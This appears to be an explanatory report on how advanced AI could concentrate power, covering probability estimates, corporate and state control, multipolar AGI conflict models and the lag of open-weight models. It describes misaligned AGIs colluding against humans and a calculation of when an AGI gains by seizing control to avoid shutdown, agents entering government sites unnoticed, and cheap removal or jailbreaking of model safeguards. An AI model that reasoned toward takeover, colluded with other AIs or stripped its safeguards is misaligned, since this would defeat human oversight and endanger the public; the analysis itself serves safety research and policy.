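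Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people keep their votes although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that people value political equality for its own sake, but she doubts that this will reliably protect voting rights, since most of the world's people don't live in democracies and AI-written content may change what voters believe. The comparison with pensioners is also limited, because pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day.

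### The Forethought estimates

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Forethought's newsletter carried the essay, and it appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 November. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the problem of intent alignment.

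The total depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 60 per cent chance of success. The probability of both is 48 per cent, and the risk from such futures is 0.48 × 0.23, or about 11 per cent. A lower probability for either would reduce the estimated risk.

More than half of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. This figure is lower mainly because the company's home government could notice the threat and intervene.

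These figures come from mixing gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were themselves more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a judgement into smaller ones can reveal inconsistencies, but it cannot replace evidence, and no one has observed a world with superintelligence. Small errors in the inputs also multiply. In an invented example, a plotter who must overcome four obstacles, with a 70 per cent chance at each, succeeds 24 per cent of the time. If the chance at each obstacle is 60 per cent, the result falls to 13 per cent, and if it is 80 per cent, the result rises to 41 per cent. This helps to explain why the essay gives wide ranges. The total of 23 per cent is one informed person's opinion, and it would be a mistake to treat it like a measured accident rate.

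The other 77 per cent also includes bad outcomes. A ruling clique of 40 people would fall outside the definition. So would the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, if no small group gained that influence.

### Whether a company could escape its government

The low figure for company leaders is based on the belief that a government would notice a dangerous firm in time and could stop it. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how this protection might fail. She starts by observing that societies increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. At present, societies can choose between several closely matched suppliers.

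An intelligence explosion could end this choice by turning a lead of a few months into an enormous gap. Human institutions and other companies' AI might then be no match for the leading company's systems. The police and the army would have to rely on that one company, and if its AI were loyal to the chief executive, both would in effect be full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

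Cotra gives no probability for this outcome and says it depends on how fast AI improves. Her whole argument is compatible with the 8 per cent estimate. She and nonplus disagree about how much a government would see, and what it could do, while the gap was opening.

Officials would probably not see enough. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the White House accord of September 2026 because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports. Görgen also describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator without the company noticing, so the company could not have reported it to the government.

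Oversight has improved a little since then. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Incident reports might not reveal that a company was pulling far ahead, though, because a secret research programme might have no accidents to report.

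The government's means of stopping a firm look stronger, at least on paper. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the US government can seize almost any private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government takes control of a company by seizing all 100 million of its shares, worth $2 each, and paying $200 million. Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public, but Porcaro thinks the government might get the company at a steep discount.

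Owning a company would not guarantee control of its AI, because the models might still follow the former chief executive's instructions. Officials could send police to the data centres or cut off the electricity, but this would work only while the state's own forces did not depend on the company's AI. The government therefore goes from strong to weak over the course of Cotra's story. The 8 per cent estimate is reasonable if officials learn of a runaway lead within weeks, but probably too low if it takes them many months.

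Cotra proposes two rules to keep the gap from opening unnoticed. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check that they complied. The first rule would give a government access to the same systems as the firm. The second would restore a form of refusal, since an AI that follows the law would reject a chief executive's order to help with a coup.

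One of Cotra's readers, Linch, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. That would address the risk from an ambitious chief executive, but it would give the executive branch great influence over what AI systems value and who may use them. Hadshar similarly argues that government oversight in general can make a power grab harder for a company but easier for an official. A chief executive could also join forces with a head of government, and would then not need to escape state control.

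### What many developers can and cannot prevent

Competition limits what an AI company can demand from its customers, but it does much less to limit what a powerful customer can do with the AI. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could make military systems personally loyal even if many equally capable companies were competing to supply them. The leader would need only one willing supplier, just as the Pentagon could turn to other firms when Anthropic refused its terms. To prevent this, all the capable suppliers would have to refuse together, which is difficult when each can win a contract by agreeing.

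Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, is a better defence against hidden loyalties. If one company's drones secretly served its chief executive, they would make up only part of the force, and the other companies' systems could help to detect or resist them. Having several suppliers doesn't help when the buyer is plotting, because a president can ask every supplier for the same loyalty. Cotra adds that a policy of keeping several companies level would be hard to carry out precisely, and that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe.

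Rivalry between countries has a similar limitation. If eight states had comparable AI, and one ruler and two advisers ran each state with an obedient AI workforce, the world would be multipolar, but only 24 people would make all the important decisions. That is few enough to meet nonplus's definition.

International competition might even push countries in this direction. Fear of a rival gives a government reasons to automate its army quickly, keep its AI work secret and merge its national projects. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile gives a fictional example in which the United States, afraid that China will overtake it, places all its AI development under a council of officials and executives. The council's AI advisers quietly favour the company that provides them. Within a few years, executives at that company and one other can steer every major decision. Each step in the story looks like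 a sensible response to the threat from abroad.

Foreign rivals make it harder for a bad regime to last. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were visibly richer. An unchecked ruler in a multipolar world would face the same dangers. Hadshar worries that AI could one day enforce permanent agreements, which would let several rulers divide the world and stop competing, though nobody knows whether such enforcement is technically possible. Competition from abroad offers citizens more hope if at least one rival still keeps its own leaders in check.

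### Courts, elections and slow adoption

For now, both governments and AI companies have to answer to courts. Anthropic won at least a partial court victory over the Pentagon. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But judges depend on officials and police to carry out their rulings. They can do a lot to slow a leader who still needs those people, but much less if the leader has replaced them with loyal machines.

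Elections also still change who holds power. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026) recounts how the Democrats won control of Congress in November. Money from the AI industry has had less effect on politics than many people expected. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In the last quarter before the elections it reported no new donations, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an economy in which most voters still have jobs, so it cannot show how elections would work when hardly anyone does.

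AI might also make voters harder to fool. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Page also describes a darker possibility, closer to the surveillance state in Orwell's *1984*. Hadshar shares some of the hope, but she expects powerful people to have much better systems and more data than everyone else. Citizens can use even a modest AI model to catch a politician contradicting an old speech, but it would be far less useful for uncovering a secret agreement between a president and an AI company, because the evidence would not be public.

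Most people with power also have selfish reasons to resist its extreme concentration. Generals, billionaires and the heads of trailing AI companies would all lose influence if someone else took control. Hadshar accepts this but doubts they would act together in time. A war or mass unemployment might distract them, or they might mistake the danger for ordinary corruption. Rising share prices could also make them so rich that they stopped objecting.

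Slow progress would make some routes much less likely. Without an intelligence explosion, no company is likely to gain the overwhelming lead that Cotra fears, and courts and legislatures would have more time to respond. A head of state could still build a loyal army, and Hadshar thinks the gradual economic routes matter more in a slower world. Slow progress could also give manual workers more power for a while. If AI takes over office work before robots can do most manual jobs, they may be able to demand higher wages and stronger political protections. They would have to secure those protections before machines could do their jobs too.

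## Whether rival AI powers can stay in balance

Courts and elections can restrain a leader at home, but no court can give orders to several states that each have advanced AI, so those states can only restrain one another. In the traditional theory, outlined in an essay from the Hoover Institution, a rising power's neighbours see it as a threat and try to balance it, but outright military superiority can replace that balance with hegemony. Advanced AI might give one power that superiority within weeks.

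### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that one AI will defeat all the others. They consider AGIs that seek power for themselves, but the same calculation applies to a government or firm that uses an obedient AGI as a weapon.

The simplest version has a leader, which tries to disable its rival permanently, and a follower, which tries to finish a defence first. Takeoff time is how long a new AGI needs before it can act freely and plan an attack or a defence. The lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack, and defence time is how long the follower then needs to plan and carry out its defence.

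Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower starts later by the length of the lag, and then needs its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore wins if:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

If both sides' takeoffs last equally long, whether one week or ten years, they delay both sides equally and don't change who finishes first. If the follower's takeoff lasts 20 days longer, the effect is the same as 20 more days of lag. Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff mattered, because a leader that accelerates first may become far more capable than its rival. The model leaves this out by assuming that a finished defence always works, however strong the attacker is.

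It makes eight assumptions in all:

- There are only two AGIs.
- The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue other goals.
- Each makes its move as soon as it can.
- Each knows whether it is ahead.
- An attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one.
- There is only one round.
- Neither side knows what the other has decided.
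- The two sides cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Being able to defend faster than the leader can attack is not enough for the follower, because it also has to make up for its late start. If two AGIs were three months apart, like the best closed and open-weight models in December 2026, the follower would have no chance unless an attack took more than three months.

Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest treating them as random, with normal distributions (bell curves). Suppose the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 10, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 days. The leader's margin is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time, which averages 15 + 10 − 30 = −5 days. Its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 3² + 3², or about 5.2 days. The leader wins if the margin is above zero. Zero is 0.96 standard deviations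 above the average, so the leader wins about 17 per cent of the time.

If the lag averages 25 days instead, the average margin becomes +5 days and the chance of a unipolar outcome rises to 83 per cent.

| Average lag | Average margin for the leader | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | −10 days | 3% |
| 15 days | −5 days | 17% |
| 20 days | 0 days | 50% |
| 25 days | +5 days | 83% |
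| 30 days | +10 days | 97% |

The result is this sensitive partly because the standard deviations are only three days, which is very confident for events that nobody has observed. If each were 10 days, lags of 15 and 25 days would give chances of about 39 and 61 per cent. The model is useful for showing which times matter, but it cannot produce a forecast until someone can estimate those times.

### When the leader can choose

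In practice, the leading AGI could decide not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for this by letting each AGI weigh its chances against what it could gain and lose. Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning, and let *W*, *F* and *N* be the values it places on a successful attack, a failed attack and no attack. The leader attacks if *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *N*, that is, if *p* is greater than (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

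If victory is worth 100, peace 50 and failure 0 (invented values), the leader needs a 50 per cent chance of winning to justify an attack. It would hold back in the example with a 15-day lag and attack in the one with a 25-day lag. If failure is only slightly worse than peace, with *F* at 45, a 9 per cent chance is enough and the leader would attack in both examples. If failure means a ruinous war, with *F* at −300, it needs about an 88 per cent chance and would attack in neither. A balance can therefore survive even when the leader would probably win, as long as losing would be terrible.

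Letting each side choose whether to attack or defend makes less difference. The follower's attack can succeed only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the original example, the follower would need about 45 days and the leader only 10. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will still tend to attack and followers to defend. They reason that a failed attack leaves the leader about as well off as a successful defence would. This may be true of two computer programs, but it's a poor assumption about states whose rivals have nuclear weapons.

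In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's analysis, uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. An AGI that might be behind risks being attacked before it finishes its own attack, so it has more reason to defend. Developers already face some of this uncertainty because rivals keep their strongest models private. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each AGI less information about its opponents.

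Secrecy could also start a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two sides might both go to war expecting to win. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps similarly argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, in which states may miscalculate. The disagreement over secrecy is largely about whether rivals can bargain. Knowing each other's strength helps them agree on terms if they can make deals, but if they can't, it mainly lets the stronger side see that it is safe to attack.

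The more rivals a leader has, the harder it is to defeat them all. A leader with an independent 83 per cent chance of defeating each of four rivals has a 47 per cent chance of defeating all four, and it must divide its resources among the attacks. Real chances would not be independent, because rivals that use the same software may have the same weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a varied population of AGIs to be harder to conquer.

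Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumption that bargaining fails needs a defence, because war is wasteful and both sides could usually do better by settling. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may still fight because they have private information about their strength and an incentive to lie about it, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AGIs. For example, a follower that hands over resources for peace makes the leader stronger, and the leader can still attack later.

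### Herd's argument about the spread of AGI

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a multipolar world would be unstable even if every AI did what its owner wanted. The argument has five premises:

1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders. People who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. An obedient AGI is also probably easier to build than one with good values of its own.
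2. Nobody will use the first AGI to stop others from building one. If progress is fairly slow, that would require sabotage by hacking, followed by elaborate monitoring. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owners may not dare to make it.
3. AGI will therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. These AGIs will be able to improve themselves. An owner could hide one underground or in space, with factories that build more factories, until it had invented a decisive weapon.
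5. Whoever strikes first will probably win, because it is easier to cause an explosion by surprise than to stop one.

According to this argument, some owner will eventually attack, and ruthless owners are likely to do so before decent ones. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played once by many players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all kept the peace. An owner who wants to rule the world faces these incentives. But an owner who prefers peace whenever others are peaceful isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and attacks only out of fear. Reliable information that nobody else is preparing to attack could remove that fear.

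One aggressive owner may be enough to upset the balance. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack. With five owners, the chance that at least one attacks is about 5 per cent a year and 40 per cent over a decade. With a hundred owners, it is 63 per cent in a single year. Herd similarly thinks that a few government-controlled superintelligences could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

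The claim that nobody will stop the spread of AGI is in tension with the claim that the first to strike will win. If a surprise attack can defeat every rival, the first owner of an AGI could launch one to stop anyone else from building an AGI. Herd came to accept something like this after discussing the essay with readers. He now expects the first groups with AGI to try to stop the others even if it is risky, and hopes they will declare a moratorium and share the benefits widely. If they succeeded, the multipolar world would end before AGI had spread. If they would be too weak to stop the others, a later first strike also looks less likely to succeed.

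However, showing that most forms of attack would fail does not refute the argument, because an attacker can choose the method and would look for one that would succeed. Eli Tyre, whose version Herd quotes, says the danger depends on whether there is a form of conflict that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side and that someone can prepare cheaply or quietly.

### What could deter or stop an attacker

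Slower AI progress could help protect the balance by giving followers time to catch up or by making new weapons slower to develop, although a longer takeoff does nothing by itself in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Defenders can also use AI to build more factories and computers, so fast growth does not necessarily favour the attacker. Herd worries, however, that a ruthless owner would start expanding earlier and in secret. If hidden factories doubled their output every month, a six-month head start would give the attacker a 64-fold advantage over an equally fast rival that started from the same size. Whether anyone notices the factories may therefore matter more than how fast AI improves overall.

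Retaliation could deter an AI's owner who has something to lose. A state losing the AI race may still have nuclear weapons, which it can fire without equally good AI. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. In an essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Fearon argues that states could thwart these efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the leader could still suffer terrible losses even if it finished its attack before the follower finished an AI defence.

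Rendall and colleagues warn that even under nuclear deterrence, an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. They doubt that a state would start a preventive war merely because a rival was building advanced AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But a government might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way. States might also try to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

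Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has held so far with only nine participants. AGI could have many more owners, some without a country or population to protect. Retaliation wouldn't deter someone who hardly cares about surviving, and it can't be aimed at an attacker nobody can identify.

Trade would give the leader another reason to keep the peace. The leader's rivals might make some goods more cheaply, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that those rivals could impose sanctions after a failed attack. In their formula, access to cheaper goods raises the value of peace, and the threat of sanctions lowers the value of failure. This incentive would weaken if the leader's AGI could produce nearly everything at home, or if the leader expected to capture its rivals' factories intact.

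Monitoring could expose an attack before it was ready. Herd suggests that a coalition of AGI owners could watch for dangerous projects everywhere, perhaps with encryption that protects people's privacy, though he doesn't know whether such encryption is possible. The members would need to trust one another enough to share what they found, which would be easier for five governments than for a thousand firms.

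Many independent powers can keep order without a ruler if each expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. This requires a good chance of detecting an attack, some way to stop it before it succeeds, and a punishment that outweighs the possible gain. An attacker who needs 20 secret steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, has a 12 per cent chance of completing them all unnoticed. This puts large conspiracies at a disadvantage, which may persist even when the conspirators use AI.

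Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that defensive AIs face limits that a hostile AI does not. A company's defensive AI must obey the law, so it can't break into a suspicious server that belongs to someone else. A police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own country, and a military AI acting abroad could start a war. Defenders also have to succeed in every field where a single defeat would be enough for a takeover, and the balance between attack and defence differs between fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

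An attacker has to escape notice at every step, which is harder if the plan requires a robot army, with its mines, factories and power plants. Defenders have to be ready for every kind of attack, and their task becomes harder if a few people can make a deadly pathogen in a small laboratory. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the overall balance between attack and defense is uncertain, so a world with many AIs might face an existential threat even after alignment was solved.

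Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might also let states make promises they could not break. Two governments could, for instance, jointly inspect an AI and give it the power to enforce their agreement. Neither would then have to trust the other's word, which would remove one of Fearon's causes of war. But the inspectors would have to be sure how the AI would behave, and nobody can yet tell this from a model's weights. An agreement that no party could escape would also come close to Bostrom's singleton, because the system enforcing it could overrule all the rivals, even though they would still exist.

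### Cooperation between rival AIs against people

The balance considered so far is between owners who control their AIs. If the AIs had their own goals and worked together, it could fail even if no owner struck first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much less optimistic about a stable multipolar world because it assumes that alignment is hard.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when a single misaligned AGI would gain by seizing control. Suppose the AGI earns one unit of reward per time step, values each step 1 per cent less than the one before, and faces a 1 per cent chance per step that people will shut it down. Staying obedient is then worth about 50 units. A takeover is worth 99 units minus whatever the AGI loses in carrying it out, so the AGI gains if that loss is below about 49 units. The calculation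 assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that the AGI places no value on human welfare or obedience.

In a multipolar world, a single AGI might be too weak to take over because other owners' systems would help stop it, but several AGIs might succeed together. Each could want to avoid shutdown, even if their owners were enemies and they shared no other goals. They could pass information to one another, overlook one another's violations, or refuse to act against a takeover. Saklakov notes that two misaligned AGIs might cooperate against humans or compete with each other, but leaves this case as an open problem.

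AIs that conspired to take power would have some of the same difficulties as rival states. Each would have to trust the others to share power afterwards, and one that expected betrayal might do better by exposing the plot. Technology that let AIs make binding agreements would help them overcome this distrust, just as it would help their owners keep the peace. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest cutting or guarding the communication lines between AIs, or developing systems that inherently resist collusion. Guarding the lines would be difficult if the owners also wanted their AIs to trade, negotiate and monitor one another.

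Misaligned AIs could disempower people without agreeing on everything, or even while fighting one another. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares people in such a world to chimpanzees, who have almost no say in what happens to the earth even though no single human or institution rules it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful that people would be safer among many AGIs than under one, partly because some might be aligned. Carlsmith's comparison shows only that a balance of power among AIs could exclude people.

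### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any attack or conspiracy, through a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Institutions that no longer need people's work would have less reason to serve them, and AI could weaken people's direct influence as voters and consumers.

Competition can reduce human influence even if few firms or governments want that, because each is trying to keep up with its rivals. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. A government that protects human jobs may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politicians, who can then change the rules in favour of further automation.

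*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, a government may look irresponsible if it doesn't adopt the best AI. As AI takes over more military work, operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. Both armies could end up outside human control even if neither ever gains an advantage. A stable balance could prolong this process, because each side would always have a reason to keep automating.

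According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Delegating work to AI is not enough to cause this. A country that lets AI run its railways still has control if its parliament can reverse the decision, but it may have lost control if nobody remembers how to run the railways and every attempt to change the system would cause a disaster.

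*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers could slow or reverse the process within a country. They are less effective against competition from abroad, because a country that restricts AI may fall behind economically or militarily. They also help only while officials, or the AI systems that replace them, carry out voters' decisions.

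The scenario's timing is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress long before people became powerless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI, so the early stages may be less of a contest between humans and machines than the theory suggests. Workers who still had bargaining power in that period could demand limits on automation, but competition would pressure a country to abandon them unless its rivals accepted similar limits.

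## What makes an AI system unconstrained

Competition can also push developers to drop the limits on their own models. A capable AI system is unconstrained if it lacks effective limits on behaviour that could cause serious harm. Those limits might be refusals learned in training, monitoring by the developer, legal rules or a simple lack of access to tools. Such systems come about in four quite different ways:

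- A stripped model had safeguards when its developer released it, but somebody has since removed them.
- An unguarded model never had any, or had only token ones, because its developer chose to build it that way.
- A straying model breaks its developer's limits on its own, although the developer wants them to hold and nobody has tampered with it.
- An obedient model with an unrestrained owner follows orders faithfully, and the owner accepts no limits on those orders.

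An unguarded model will help almost anyone. An obedient model may turn away every outside criminal and still carry out its owner's crimes.

Nobody can recall a released model after users strip out its safeguards, so the developer has to act before release, by withholding the weights or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training. When a developer chooses not to add safeguards, the remedy is to change that decision through law or pressure from customers. A model that strays from its developer's intentions is an engineering failure, which the developer has every reason to fix with better training, closer monitoring and more secure test environments. These fixes don't help against an unrestrained owner, who would only gain from a more reliable model. Other people have to restrain that owner, or the model has to put the law above the owner's orders, as Cotra proposes.

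No AI system is completely unconstrained, because even one stripped of its safeguards needs chips, electricity and servers. Moonshot's largest models have roughly three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, the parameters take up about three terabytes, around ten times the memory of a leading AI chip, so the models won't run on a home computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

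A model's own abilities also limit what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network that nobody was defending. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model stalled at about the eleventh of the attack's 32 steps. Money was hardly an obstacle, since a run cost an estimated $46. A system can also be unconstrained for one kind of harm but not another. For example, a model that answers any question about hacking may know too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen.

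### Why safeguards on open-weight models do not last

A model gets most of its knowledge from a huge body of text. Its refusals come from a much shorter round of training afterwards, which teaches the model when to decline but leaves the knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can undo that last round with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who reversed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it on harmless data for another purpose.

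Closed models have the same weakness in principle. Researchers have removed one model's safeguards through the retraining service its developer offered to customers. But that developer could detect the abuse and close the account. Closed developers also run filters and monitoring on their own servers, which downloaded copies of a model lack. AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered their evaluations of recent open-weight models.

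Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that later finds a flaw can only publish a corrected version, and people who prefer the old one can keep it. Few people have the skill and computing power to remove safeguards from a very large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one person can do it and share the result with everyone else.

The developer's safety tests lose much of their value for the same reason. They apply to the model as released, and Toh and Jain argue that they reveal little about the altered versions others will make. A developer must therefore judge a release by what the model could become, and the available tests are poorly suited to this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites AI researcher David Krueger's warning to Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that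 it is safe.

### Training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive later retraining. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because users can't recover knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the data used to train models with about seven billion parameters. The models withstood retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

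Those models were tiny by the standards of late 2026. AISI wrote in mid-2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues still list tampering as a major danger of open release, and three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer. Tamper resistance has therefore had partial success in small models, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to protect large ones.

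Moonshot tried something similar on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and announced the measure itself when it introduced the model in October (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

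The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it removed only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made (9.5 of 57.5 points). Much of the remaining gain probably came from better general programming, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs can also find bugs to exploit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much additional training, so filtering the new material could not remove skills K3 already had. The weights have been public since 4 November, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

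Moonshot's experiment still made the model less useful to a casual attacker, and it showed that a developer can reduce a dangerous skill while staying at the top of the open-weight rankings. Removing the skill completely might also remove much of the programming ability that customers want.

### Models released without real safeguards

Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September anyone could get the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

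Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also met little resistance from GLM-5.2, so the conclusion that GLM's safeguards are weak is credible. GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, which makes it a borderline case, but they fail most of the time and so offer little protection.

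Anthropic's Mythos models lack such safeguards too, but Anthropic limits the danger by controlling who has access. Z.ai also controlled access until it published its model's weights. A model's failure to refuse requests matters much less if the developer knows its users and can still deny them access, so a regulator worried about unguarded models has to consider who can use a model as well as how it answers.

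### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between open and closed models determines how soon a capability at today's frontier could appear in a system that nobody can restrict. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured this lag in May 2026 by comparing models on a broad index of benchmarks (standard tests). In October, Barry measured it using Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones.

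| Measured by | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can finish | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
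| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This method favours open models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and required the open model to win in only 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

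Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up on cyber tasks.

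*How far behind are open models?* measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open model reaching the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The 8–10 month gap on private benchmarks comes from many such pairs.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because a developer can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. But the estimate from private tests may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform slightly worse. Some of the private tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI funded one and has access to most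 of its problems. The true general lag in mid-2026 was probably between four and ten months, and more likely in the upper half of that range for unfamiliar work.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. Raschka's figure of 93 days dates from a month after Moonshot published its weights, so it does not contradict Epoch's longer average. On the same day, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

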